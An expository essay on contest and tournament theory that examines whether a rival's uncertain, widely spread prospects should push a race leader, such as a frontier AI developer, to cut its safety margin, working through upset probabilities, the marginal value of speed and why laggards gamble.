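# Racing against an uncertain rival: how the spread of a competitor's prospects affects speed and safety

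## Leads, spreads and the chance of an upset

In economics, a contest is a situation in which competitors spend effort, money or other resources to raise their chances of winning a prize. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya include lobbying, litigation, wars, political campaigns, sports and patent races among their examples in *Contest Functions*. A race is a contest won by whoever finishes first.

*Simple Equilibria in General Contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2019) compares economists' three standard models of contests, which differ mainly in how they treat luck. In a Tullock contest, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total contributions, so someone who contributes 60 out of 100 wins 60% of the time. In an all-pay auction, the largest contribution always wins. In a Lazear–Rosen tournament, the best performer wins, but performance is effort plus a random element, so the better-prepared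 side can lose.

The theory of research races began with firms competing for patents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on patent-race papers from 1979 to 1987 and on more recent models of competition in artificial intelligence (AI), where the prize itself may be dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) give a simple version of the problem, in which two states compete to build a powerful military technology. Each state has some research capability and chooses how much to invest in safety, and each unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit. The winner then uses the technology. If it invested little in safety, it may well cause a disaster that harms both states.

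Suppose one competitor in such a race, the leader, has better average prospects than the others, which are then the trailing competitors. The leader keeps a safety margin: precautions that slow it down and lower the chance of a disaster. It has an obvious reason to worry about a rival whose average prospects are nearly as good as its own. It may also worry about a dark horse, a trailing competitor whose prospects are widely spread, so that it will probably lose but may win by a lot. The argument for hurrying against a dark horse has four premises:

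1. The rival's prospects are widely spread.
2. A wide spread raises the chance of an upset, meaning the probability that the trailing competitor finishes first.
3. A higher chance of an upset makes speed worth more to the leader.
4. The extra value of speed justifies a smaller safety margin.

The first question is how the spread of a rival's prospects affects the chance of an upset. It involves only probability, not strategy, so arithmetic can get most of the way to an answer. Someone can accept that dark horses win more often than their averages suggest and still deny that hurrying helps much against them, or agree that it helps but think it sacrifices too much safety.

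### Averages and spreads

The mean of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. The standard deviation measures how far results typically fall from the mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, weighted the same way. A research team certain to make 50 points of progress has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 0. A team with even chances of 40 and 60 has the same mean and a standard deviation of 10.

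Going from the first team to the second is a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) compared four definitions of when one random quantity is "more variable" than another with the same mean: it equals the other plus noise, every risk-averse person likes it less, it has more weight in its tails, with probability moved there from the centre, or it has greater variance. They proved that the first three definitions are equivalent but the fourth is not. A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but a quantity can have greater variance than another with the same mean without being a mean-preserving spread of it.

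For the bell-shaped normal distribution, a higher variance does mean more uncertainty, as Bastani and colleagues note. About 68% of its results fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two.

### Where the spread comes from

A rival's prospects can be widely spread because research depends on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this luck with a number they call decisiveness, which sets how likely a small lead in performance is to bring victory. They expect decisiveness to be low when builders must search a wide space of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an old one. In their formula, a competitor one unit behind in performance wins 38% of the time at a decisiveness of 0.5 and about 2% at a decisiveness of 4.

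The rival may also choose its spread. A laboratory can put its budget into a steady programme or a long shot, and a competitor that expects to lose with the steady programme has reason to choose the long shot.

A leader may also have to guess at a rival's position, even when the rival knows that position exactly. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty from luck, and compare races in which capabilities are public, private or unknown even to the states that have them. They quote Albert Einstein's remark in *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. His uncertainty came from being unable to see the German programme, rather than from its luck. Secrecy can also affect safety. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time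 until deployment, and find that the delay makes it harder for both to keep to a safe pace.

The source of the spread makes no difference when computing the chance of an upset. Bastani and colleagues call the random element in their model "skill" and remark that other economists interpret the same term as noise, luck or measurement error, but the equations are the same. The source does affect what a leader can do about the spread. Research cannot remove a rival's luck, but it could reduce a spread that comes from the leader's own ignorance, even if nothing changes in the rival's laboratory.

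### The chance of an upset

Let the leader's result and the trailing competitor's result each follow a normal distribution, measured in points of progress at the moment that decides the race. Write σ_L and σ_T for the two standard deviations and d for the gap, the difference between the two averages. The higher result wins. What matters then is the difference between the two results, which is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation

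σ = √(σ_L² + σ_T² − 2ρσ_Lσ_T).

This σ is the combined spread. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the two results: 0 if they are independent, positive if the competitors tend to do well or badly together, negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. An upset happens when the difference falls below zero, and the probability of that is

chance of an upset = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out below x.

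This is a Lazear–Rosen tournament with normally distributed luck. Jia and colleagues derive the same form by adding normal noise to each side's effort and comparing the totals. The expression under the root was also central to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 work on perception, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* and *Three Psychophysical Laws*. Thurstone ran the calculation in reverse, using how often people judged one thing greater than another to infer the distance between the two.

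If the gap is 10, the leader's standard deviation is 3, the rival's is 4 and their results are independent, then σ is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the chance of an upset is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Luck that affects both competitors equally cancels out of the difference between their results, so a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on the same uncertain science, lowers σ to 3.6 and the chance to 0.3%. With a correlation of −0.5, σ rises to 6.1 and the chance to 5%.

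Now hold the gap at 10 and let the combined spread grow.

| Combined spread σ | d/σ | Chance of an upset | Chance that the rival wins by more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 40.1% | 30.9% |

The premise holds in this model, and the effect is large. As the spread widens, the rival's chance of winning rises from 1 in 44 to 2 in 5, even though its average stays the same. The rival is a dark horse because, at a spread of 40, most of its wins are by more than the margin it was expected to lose by (last column).

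The 40% could reflect both real variation in the rival's results and the leader's ignorance of where the rival stands. Suppose the leader's own result is certain, and the rival's luck contributes a standard deviation of 3, its long shots 4 and the leader's ignorance 12, all independently. The squares add up to 169, so σ is 13 and the leader should put the chance of an upset at 22%. If the leader then learned exactly where the rival stood, and it stood where the leader had guessed, σ would fall to 5 and the chance would be 2.3% again.

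### Why the rival stays below one half

The chances in the third column of the table rise toward 50% more and more slowly. Doubling the spread again, to 80, raises the chance only to 45%. No amount of spread raises it above one half, and this is true of any symmetric distribution. If the difference between the two results is symmetric around d, the trailing competitor is as likely to win (a difference below 0) as the leader is to win by more than 2d. These outcomes cannot both happen, so neither can have a probability above one half.

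The same ceiling appears in a model of the race to artificial superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the laggard a chance of winning of 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)) when both sides take equal precautions, where Δ is the gap in capability and σ is technological uncertainty. With a gap of 0.2, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the laggard's chance from 12% to 27%. As σ grows without limit, the chance approaches one half.

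Roussel and colleagues describe this σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the formula does not fit that description, because the two sides' chances always add up to 1 and so somebody always wins. Jia and colleagues discuss contest functions that allow a draw, in which an extra constant in the denominator leaves some probability that nobody gets the prize, and they suggest patent races as a natural application. Such a function is the right way to model doubt about whether superintelligence can be built, because that doubt lowers both competitors' chances, whereas a larger σ moves chances from the leader to the laggard.

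If the spread of the rival's possible scores is not symmetric, the rival can have a better than even chance of winning despite a lower average. Suppose the leader is certain to score 100, while the rival scores 105 with probability 60% and 67.5 with probability 40%. The rival's average is 90, ten points behind, but it wins three races in five. Calling it the trailing competitor is correct by the averages but not very informative, because it usually does slightly better than the leader and occasionally does much worse.

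### Where the premise fails

More spread can also make an upset less likely. Suppose again that the leader scores 100 for certain. A rival equally likely to score 79 or 101 averages 90 and wins half the time. Now add an independent coin flip worth plus or minus 11 points. The rival scores 68 or 112 with probability 25% each and 90 with probability 50%. Its average is unchanged, its distribution is still symmetric, and the change is a mean-preserving spread by Rothschild and Stiglitz's definition. Yet its chance of winning falls from 50% to 25%, because the coin flip moves half of the probability that was just above the leader's score to below it.

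The example is contrived, and the premise holds under a simple condition. If the mean difference between the two results stays fixed and every deviation from it grows in the same proportion, the chance of an upset never falls, whatever the shape of the distribution. Widening a normal distribution meets this condition, but other changes that raise a rival's variance may not, so knowing only that the variance has risen is not enough to rule out a fall in the chance of an upset.

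Even with normal distributions, correlation can make an upset less likely as the rival's spread grows. The premise is about the rival's spread, but the formula uses the combined spread, and one can fall as the other rises. Suppose the leader has a standard deviation of 10, the gap is 10 and the correlation is 0.8. A rival with a standard deviation of 2 has an 11.9% chance of an upset, but one with a standard deviation of 6 has only a 5.7% chance. The more variable rival is less able to take advantage of the leader's bad years because it tends to have bad years at the same time. This can happen only while σ_T is below ρσ_L, which rules out a true dark horse, far more uncertain than the leader. It might still happen with two laboratories working from the same published ideas.

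The normal distribution also has thin tails, which makes it unreliable for very unlikely upsets. A logistic distribution, the kind that underlies the formulas of Emery-Xu and Roussel, is similar near the centre. With the same standard deviation, it gives a 2.6% chance of an upset at two standard deviations, against 2.3% for the normal. At four standard deviations it gives 0.07% against 0.003%, more than twenty times as much. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, point out that even heavier tails are common in the sales of creative and innovative products. The figures in the table are therefore more reliable for moderate gaps than for very large ones.

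### Many outsiders

A leader seldom faces just one rival. Ryvkin and Drugov write that in winner-take-all settings generally, more competitors mean a greater chance that someone else gets a better draw. Suppose the leader's own result is certain and ten independent rivals each have a 2.3% chance of beating it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. With thirty-one such rivals, the leader is more likely to lose than to win, though each rival's own chance is still only 2.3%.

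This depends partly on the leader's result being certain. If the leader's spread is as large as each rival's, and every pairwise chance is still 2.3%, the chance that at least one of ten rivals beats the leader is about 13%. Much of each rival's chance now comes from the leader doing badly, and when the leader does badly it tends to lose to several rivals at once. In the extreme case, all the uncertainty is in the leader's result and the ten rivals are certain to tie with one another, so ten rivals are no more likely to produce an upset than one.

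Even with a single rival, very different competitors can have the same chance of an upset, because the formula uses d and σ only through their ratio. A competitor 2 points behind with a combined spread of 2 has a 15.9% chance, and so does a competitor 10 points behind with a combined spread of 10. If the leader gains one more point, its lead grows by half a standard deviation over the closer rival but only a tenth of one over the more distant rival.

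## When an uncertain rival makes speed more valuable

One more point of progress lowers the chance of an upset from 15.9% to 6.7% against the rival 2 points behind. Against the more uncertain rival 10 points behind, it lowers the chance from the same 15.9% to only 13.6%.

The third premise, that a higher chance of an upset makes speed worth more to the leader, does not always hold. It depends on why the chance is higher. If a trailing competitor's average prospects improve and their spread stays the same, speed becomes more valuable. If the spread grows, speed becomes more valuable up to a point, then less valuable.

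### The marginal value of speed

One more unit of progress changes the winner only if the leader would otherwise have lost by less than one unit. Its value is therefore the chance of an upset, in which the leader loses, multiplied by the share of upsets that are that narrow. A wider spread makes upsets more likely but reduces the share that are narrow. With a gap of 10, widening the combined spread from 5 to 40 raises the chance of an upset from 2.3% to 40.1% but lowers the share of upsets that are narrow from 39% to 2%.

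For very small gains in progress, calculus gives a neat formula. The leader wins with probability Φ(d/σ), and the marginal value of speed is how fast this probability rises as the gap d grows:

marginal value of speed = φ(d/σ)/σ.

Here φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. With a gap of 10, the formula gives these values.

| Combined spread σ | Share of upsets by less than one unit | Marginal value of speed (percentage points per unit) |
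|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 14% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 6% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 2% | 1.0 |

A whole extra unit is worth slightly less than the last column suggests (0.9, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points), because each bit of extra lead makes the next bit less useful.

To find the peak, differentiate the marginal value with respect to σ. The result is

(φ(d/σ)/σ²) × (d²/σ² − 1),

which is positive when σ is smaller than d, zero when they are equal and negative when σ is larger. So the marginal value of speed peaks when the combined spread equals the gap. At the peak it is 0.242/d, and the chance of an upset is Φ(−1), or 15.9%, whatever the size of the gap.

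As a rough rule for normal distributions, then, more spread gives the leader more reason to hurry when the rival's chance of winning is below about 16%, and less reason when it is above that. In the table, the rival with a spread of 40 is more than seventeen times as likely to win as the one with a spread of 5, yet a unit of speed is worth slightly less against it. To halve the chance of an upset, the leader needs 1.4 more units of progress against the rival with a spread of 5 and 23.6 more against the rival with a spread of 40.

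A rival that is expected to lose may still win by a lot, and a little more speed cannot prevent such a win. The combined spread must be nearly twice the gap before most of the rival's wins are by more than the margin it was expected to lose by. By then, the value of speed is already falling.

Among rivals who are equally likely to win, the value of speed is inversely proportional to σ, the spread of the rival's prospects. A leader that knows only that a rival has a 16% chance of winning therefore can't tell whether a unit of speed adds twelve percentage points to its own chance of winning or a tenth of a point.

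### Probability near the leader

The value of speed also rises and then falls with spread under some other distributions, but the position of the peak depends on the distribution. With the logistic distribution, the value of speed peaks when the combined spread is 1.18 times the gap and the chance of an upset is 17.6%. The value of speed must eventually fall towards zero for any distribution whose curve has a maximum height, because stretching the curve in proportion lowers that height.

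The mechanism is easier to see if the rival's result is uniformly distributed, meaning it is equally likely to fall anywhere within w units of its average. Suppose that average is 10 units behind the leader, whose own result is certain. If w is below 10, the rival can't reach the leader, so extra speed doesn't improve the leader's chance of winning. Once w exceeds 10, each extra unit of speed raises that chance by 1/(2w), until the leader is out of reach again. The gain per unit is just under 5 percentage points when w is just above 10, 2.5 when w is 20 and 1.25 when w is 40. Meanwhile, the rival's chance of winning rises from almost nothing to 25% and then 37.5%.

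Speed is most valuable when the rival is barely able to win. When w is 11, the rival has a 4.5% chance of winning, and one extra unit reduces that to zero.

In both cases the chance of an upset is the area under the rival's curve beyond the leader, and the value of speed is the height of the curve at the leader's own position. (If the leader's result is also uncertain, use the curve for the difference between the two results and read its height at zero.) A large area can go with a low height. Consider a leader that will finish 10 units ahead unless its rival makes a breakthrough, and two possible rivals:

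- The first has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth 50 units. It wins 10% of the time, always by 40 units.
- The second has a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth anywhere from 5 to 15 units, with every value in that range equally likely. Half of these breakthroughs are big enough, so it wins 5% of the time.

Adding one unit of speed does not improve the leader's chance of beating the first rival, and neither does adding 39, while each of the next five units raises its chance of beating the second by one percentage point. Yet the first rival looks more threatening by the usual measures. Its average, counting the chance of a breakthrough, is 5 units behind the leader's, compared with 9 for the second rival. Its standard deviation is 15, compared with 3.1, and it is twice as likely to win.

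The same is true of slowing down. The leader could give up nine units of progress without raising the first rival's chance at all, but each of the first five units it gave up would raise the second rival's chance by one percentage point. These figures don't include any safety the leader might gain by slowing down.

A leader's own result is always somewhat uncertain, but a small amount of randomness hardly changes the comparison. If that result has a standard deviation of 3, a unit of speed is worth about 0.05 percentage points against the first rival and 0.95 against the second.

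The example does depend on small changes. A leader that could suddenly gain more than 40 units would remove the whole 10% chance of losing to the 50-unit breakthrough. That averages a quarter of a percentage point per unit, but the leader gets nothing if it stops halfway.

### Equal and unequal contestants

Economists first worked out how luck affects effort for contestants of equal ability, who try less hard when luck matters more. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) tried to explain why a company might triple a vice-president's salary on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills don't triple that day. They treated the president's salary as a prize that motivates the people competing for it.

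In their tournament, two workers each invest in skill to raise their output. The winner receives the larger prize, W₁, and the loser receives W₂. Each worker invests until

marginal cost of investment = (W₁ − W₂) × g(difference between the two investments),

where g is the curve for the difference between the two workers' luck. Equally able workers invest equally, so the relevant height is g(0). If each worker's luck is normal with standard deviation s, this height is 1/(2s√π), and doubling the luck halves the return to investment. It is the case d = 0 of the formula for the marginal value of speed. Any spread is larger than a gap of zero, so there is no rising part.

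An employer can offset the discouragement by widening the gap between the prizes. If luck is normally distributed, Lazear and Rosen's equations imply that the gap should grow in proportion to s. A race to build a technology usually has no organiser who can adjust the prizes.

Lazear and Rosen also considered workers of unequal ability. Getting both to invest efficiently then takes a larger gap between prizes, unless the weaker worker gets a head start equal to the whole difference in investment. If luck is normally distributed and the stronger worker leads by one standard deviation of the difference in their luck, g is at 61% of its maximum, so the gap between prizes must be 1.65 times as large as for workers of equal ability.

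Pull, Bäker and Bäker (2013), in *The Ambivalent Role of Idiosyncratic Risk in Asymmetric Tournaments*, vary the amount of luck while keeping the contestants unequal. Two employees compete for a prize, and one finds effort easier, so that employee works harder and leads. They show that as luck increases from a low level, both employees' efforts rise, peak at the same level of luck, and then fall. At the peak, the standard deviation of the combined luck equals the gap between the two efforts. This is again the condition σ = d, but here the gap results from the employees' own choices.

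In one example, the prize is worth 100 and effort costs the weaker employee twice as much as it costs the stronger one. The stronger employee's effort peaks at 9.8 and the weaker's at 4.9, both when the combined spread of their luck is 4.9. When there is little luck, both employees can predict the winner and neither has much reason to work. More luck makes effort worthwhile, until luck decides most contests. The more unequal the employees, the more luck it takes to reach the peak.

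However, the rising part requires a more lopsided contest than this example. Pull and colleagues assume enough luck for an equilibrium in which each employee settles on a definite effort, and they acknowledge that this assumption might fail at the peak when the employees are very similar. Lazear and Rosen were describing the same difficulty when they wrote that "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor." With the example's quadratic costs, the assumption fails along the whole rising part unless effort costs the weaker employee more than twice as much as the stronger one. At a ratio of two or less, the weaker employee would do better by working slightly more or slightly less. The example's ratio is exactly two, so the equilibrium exists only from the peak onwards. When the contestants are closer than that, more luck only ever reduces effort.

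This doesn't change the leader's calculation against a rival whose progress is already fixed, but it means that when luck plays little part, a leader shouldn't expect a fairly close rival to keep its effort constant.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, reach a similar result with a fixed difference in ability. Both contestants choose the same effort, and more normal noise raises it if the difference in ability is large enough. Going from a spread of σ to a larger spread σ′ lowers effort when

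½d²(1/σ² − 1/σ′²) < ln(σ′/σ).

Their printed version leaves out the ½, which can reverse the answer. For a gap of 10 and spreads of 5 and 40, the left side is 1.97 and the right side is 2.08, so effort falls slightly, as in the table. Without the ½, the left side would be 3.94 and effort would seem to rise.

Drugov and Ryvkin also explain why some increase is almost unavoidable. The total area under a probability curve is 1, so if a change in noise lowers the curve in one place without changing the range of possible results, it must raise the curve somewhere else. A contestant whose gap falls there has more reason to work.

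### When only one contestant becomes less predictable

The results so far cover cases where both contestants' luck becomes more variable together, or where the combined spread widens and it is unclear whose luck has changed. Bastani and colleagues study what happens when only one contestant's skill becomes more uncertain, which is closer to the problem of a dark horse. In their model, as in the others, a small increase in effort changes the outcome only when the two contestants would otherwise tie. The chance of a tie depends on what they call the collision density, the product of the two contestants' probability curves at the same level of skill. The product is the same for both contestants, so they choose the same effort even if one is much stronger.

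Suppose first that output is skill plus effort. One contestant's skill undergoes a mean-preserving spread, and all its possible values lie within the range of the other's. What happens to effort depends on the probability curve of the contestant whose skill has not changed:

- If that curve bends upward throughout (it is convex), both contestants work harder.
- If it is a straight line, effort stays the same.
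- If it bends downward throughout (it is concave), both work less.

Moving probability outwards makes ties more likely because, on a curve that bends upward, the average height at the two sides is greater than the height in the middle.

In the straight-line case, which serves as a benchmark, the leader is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 and the rival's scores all lie in that range. A unit of speed is then worth one percentage point, regardless of how uncertain the rival is or what its average is.

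Bastani and colleagues give an example in which effort rises with uncertainty. One contestant's skill follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so low values are the most likely and the probability density falls more and more slowly as skill increases. The other contestant's skill is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. With a prize of 1 and a cost of half the square of effort, both choose an effort of 0.38. Widening the uniform range to between 0 and 2 keeps the mean at 1 but raises effort to 0.43.

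Effort rises further if the second contestant is also weaker on average. When its skill is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.8, with a mean of 0.9, effort is 0.46. Bastani and colleagues conclude that a firm may get more effort from its existing staff by hiring someone with lower expected skill and a less certain record.

In this example, the leader has the better average but is more erratic than the newcomer. Its standard deviation is 1, against 0.52 for the newcomer, and it often does very badly. The newcomer's low results matter because they fall in the same range as the leader's bad results.

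A leader with normally distributed results is a more natural case. The normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward outside that, so it doesn't meet any of the three conditions everywhere. But the same reasoning applies to small changes in spread. If the gap is larger than the combined standard deviation, a tie lies on the part of the curve that bends upward, so a little more spread makes ties more likely, whereas if the gap is smaller, a little more spread makes them less likely. This is another way to find the peak at σ = d.

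### Why variance is the wrong measure

Drugov and Ryvkin show that treating uncertainty as variance can be badly misleading, even when contestants are equally able. Normal distributions encourage this habit because their variance fixes the whole shape of the curve around its mean. Drugov and Ryvkin compare two distributions of luck between −1 and 1. One is a triangle with height 1 − |x|, which peaks at zero. The other is a V with height |x|, so results near the extremes are the most likely. The V has three times the variance (1/2 against 1/6) and is also riskier in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense.

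With two contestants, the two distributions produce exactly the same effort, which is 0.67 for a prize of 1 and the same cost of effort as before. The efforts are also equal with three contestants, but with four the V-shaped luck produces more effort, 0.71 against 0.61.

*Tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2017) gives an even simpler case. Luck that is uniform between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, lower than the V's, and with two contestants it also produces less effort, 0.5, so in this comparison more variance goes with more effort.

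With two equal contestants, effort depends on how likely two independent draws are to tie, not on how far the likely values are from the average. The V is the triangle with its pieces rearranged, so ties are equally likely under both. Drugov and Ryvkin measure this with collision entropy, the negative logarithm of the area under the square of the probability curve. Higher collision entropy means fewer ties and less effort. With more contestants, each must beat the best of the others, so ties near the top matter more, and the V has plenty of probability there.

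When the contestants are unequal, collision entropy isn't enough either, because the marginal value of speed also depends on the size of the gap between them. Here is that value when both contestants have a triangular luck distribution and when both have a V-shaped one, with each contestant's luck ranging from −1 to 1.

| Gap | Triangular luck | V-shaped luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
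| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

A leader ahead by 0.5 has about twice as much reason to hurry when luck follows a triangular distribution as when it follows a V-shaped one. If the lead is 1.5, the V-shaped distribution gives thirteen times as much reason to hurry as the triangular one. The rival's results can have a high variance under either distribution.

One comparison does work for equal contestants. A distribution is more dispersed than another if the distance between any two of its percentiles, such as the 10th and 20th, is at least as large as in the other distribution, and larger for some pairs. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the more dispersed noise to reduce effort in every tournament of their kind, regardless of the number of contestants or how the prizes are divided. Stretching a whole distribution in proportion always satisfies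 the condition. Many other pairs of distributions cannot be ranked this way, including any two different distributions with the same finite range.

Their theorem requires identical contestants, and they point out that it fails for sufficiently unequal ones. A leader therefore can't decide how to respond to a dark horse from a measure of noise alone, even the right one. The leader needs to know how much of the rival's probability lies close to the leader's own expected result.

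Other contest models lead to the same quantity. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) models a contest with so many people that each faces a cutoff rather than particular rivals. When performance is effort plus noise, the value of extra effort to a person is the height of the noise curve at the gap between their effort and the cutoff. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) studies an organiser who doesn't know how luck is distributed and wants prizes that work well in the worst case. It restricts the possible distributions by bounding their entropy instead of their variance.

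### When effort multiplies skill

Most of these results come from models in which luck is added to effort. In research, skill may multiply effort, so a month of work produces more in a laboratory with better methods. Extra effort then matters most when the competitors tie at a high level of skill.

Making a contest less equal can raise effort, reversing a familiar result. In an example from Bastani and colleagues where output is skill multiplied by effort, two contestants have normally distributed skill with means of 0.5 and standard deviations of 1, and both choose an effort of 0.38. Raising one contestant's mean to 1.5 raises both efforts to 0.47. If output were skill plus effort, the same change would lower both efforts.

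Suppose the leader's skill averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and the rival's averages 10. As the rival's skill becomes more uncertain, ties happen at higher levels of skill, where effort is more productive, so the incentive peaks at a combined spread of about 11.3 instead of 10. The incentive still rises and then falls as the spread grows.

Ryvkin and Drugov show that taking logarithms turns a multiplicative contest into an additive one, with a suitable change in the cost of effort. But the gap and the spread must then be in logarithms too. A rival equally likely to have a skill of 5 or 15 has the same average skill as one certain to have 10, but its average in logarithms corresponds to a skill of only 8.7. Widening the spread while keeping the average skill the same has therefore also put the rival further behind.

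In the additive model with two contestants, the leader and the trailing contestant have the same incentive, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, call this a "knife-edge case". In another of their models, a contestant's ability multiplies its own effort and shrinks its opponent's. As that contest becomes less equal, the stronger contestant works harder, the weaker one works less, and their total effort rises. A leader with little reason to hurry therefore can't assume that its rival also has little reason to hurry.

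### More than one rival

The additive model gives all contestants the same incentive only when there are two of them. With three or more, each has to beat the best of the others, which differs for each contestant. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, find that stronger contestants then work harder than weaker ones if only the winner gets a prize, but less hard if everyone except the loser gets the same prize.

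The number of rivals also changes how spread affects the value of speed. Suppose a leader whose own result is certain faces ten independent rivals, each 10 units behind on average with a standard deviation of 5. A unit of speed is then worth 8.8 percentage points of win probability, about eight times as much as against one such rival. Each rival is unlikely to beat the leader, but a narrow defeat is much more likely with ten of them.

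The peak also comes at a lower standard deviation, about 6, where a unit of speed is worth 10.7 percentage points. The value then falls quickly, to 5.1 points at a standard deviation of 10 and 0.6 at 20. Extra speed that reverses a narrow defeat by one rival helps only if the leader also beats the other nine, and when rivals are very uncertain, at least one of them usually finishes ahead. At a standard deviation of 40, the leader wins fewer than one race in a hundred, and a unit of speed is worth 0.1 percentage points.

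## Why trailing competitors gamble and leaders usually do not

The calculations so far treat the rival's spread as fixed. A trailing competitor that can choose its spread may prefer a wider one, even if that lowers its average.

Suppose one round of a race is left, and the trailing competitor is one unit behind a leader that will not move again. The trailing competitor can take a safe step worth 0, or a bold step worth +2 with probability 0.4 and −2 with probability 0.6. The safe step never wins, while the bold step wins 40% of the time, even though it moves the competitor back by 0.4 units on average. Losing by three units is no worse than losing by one, so the competitor can ignore the bad outcome.

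### The price of a gamble

If results are normally distributed, each competitor's chance of winning depends only on d/σ, the gap in average progress divided by the combined spread. Doubling the spread therefore helps the trailing competitor as long as the gap less than doubles. A competitor 10 points behind would give up almost 10 more points of average progress to double the spread, while one that is 1 point behind would give up less than 1. A leader would accept twice the spread only if its lead more than doubled.

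This affects the value of speed. Suppose the leader's own result is certain and the rival can choose between two programmes. The steady one has a standard deviation of 5. The long shot has a standard deviation of 10 but lowers the rival's average progress by 6 points. The table shows the gaps under the steady programme.

| Gap | Chance of an upset, steady | Chance of an upset, long shot | Value of speed, steady (points per unit) | Value of speed, long shot (points per unit) |
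|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.4% | 18.4% | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The rival stays with the steady programme when the gap is below 6 and switches to the long shot when it is above 6. At the switching point, both programmes give the rival the same chance of winning, but the long shot has twice the spread, so speed becomes half as valuable to the leader. The gamble makes speed more valuable only when the leader is far ahead. With a gap of 15, the rival would almost certainly lose with the steady programme, but the long shot keeps the outcome uncertain.

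The leader can also cause the switch by hurrying. If it extends its lead from 5 points to 7, the rival switches to the long shot and the chance of an upset falls from 15.9% to 9.7%. It would have fallen to 8.1% if the rival had kept to the steady programme. A leader that treats its rival's programme as fixed will therefore overestimate the benefit of the extra speed.

Leaders do not always want to play safe, however. Suppose the leader in the one-round example can take the same bold step, with luck independent of the rival's, and both choose at the same time. The leader's chances of winning are then as follows.

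| | Rival takes the safe step | Rival takes the bold step |
|---|---|---|
| Leader takes the safe step | 100% | 60% |
| Leader takes the bold step | 40% | 76% |

The leader does better to match the rival's choice, whether that is to gamble or to play safe. If both gamble and the leader's bold step succeeds, the leader is 3 units up, where the rival cannot reach it. If the leader's step fails, it still wins whenever the rival's step fails too. The rival does better to choose the opposite of what the leader chooses. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its own choice alone, each picks at random. The leader takes the bold step 53% of the time and the rival 79%, and the leader wins 68% of races.

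This could not happen if the results were independent and normally distributed and the averages stayed the same, because extra spread in either competitor's results would then hurt the leader. It happens here because the steps are large compared with the lead. With a lead of 3 units, a leader that plays safe cannot lose, so it has no reason to gamble.

### Races without a last round

A trailing competitor with one round left has nothing to lose by gambling, but in a longer race a failed gamble leaves it further behind for all the remaining rounds. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, studies a race that never ends, in which each firm repeatedly chooses between a low-variance and a high-variance way to advance. He gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the low-variance option and the laggard the high-variance one.

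Trailing firms tend to gamble and leaders tend not to, usually because of the shape of the curve that relates a firm's position to its expected future profits. The curve flattens at both ends, since extending a very large lead eventually adds little profit and a firm far behind has little left to lose. It tends to bend upward for a trailing firm, so a step forward gains more than an equal step back loses, and downward for a leader, so the reverse is true. But a curve that flattens at both ends can have other bends in between, so this pattern holds only under certain conditions.

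Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, move the problem to continuous time. Two players' choices jointly set the variance of the distance between them but not its average change. Anderson and Cabral show that there is an equilibrium in which patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

A short calculation explains why patience matters. Let x be a firm's lead (negative if it trails), V(x) the value of holding that position, r the rate at which the firm discounts the future and σ² the variance of the lead per unit of time. If the lead has no tendency to grow or shrink, then

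rV(x) = current income at x + ½σ²V″(x).

The firm wants more variance when V″, which measures how the curve bends, is positive. By the equation, this happens exactly when rV is greater than current income. Since rV is the constant income that would be worth as much as the firm's uncertain prospects, a firm should gamble when it currently earns less than it can expect in the long run, and play safe when it earns more. For a patient firm, the long run includes periods ahead and periods behind, so rV lies between a leader's income and a laggard's. An impatient firm gives the long run hardly any weight and considers only whether income itself bends upward or downward near its current position. It may play safe when behind if a small setback would reduce its income more than a small advance would raise it.

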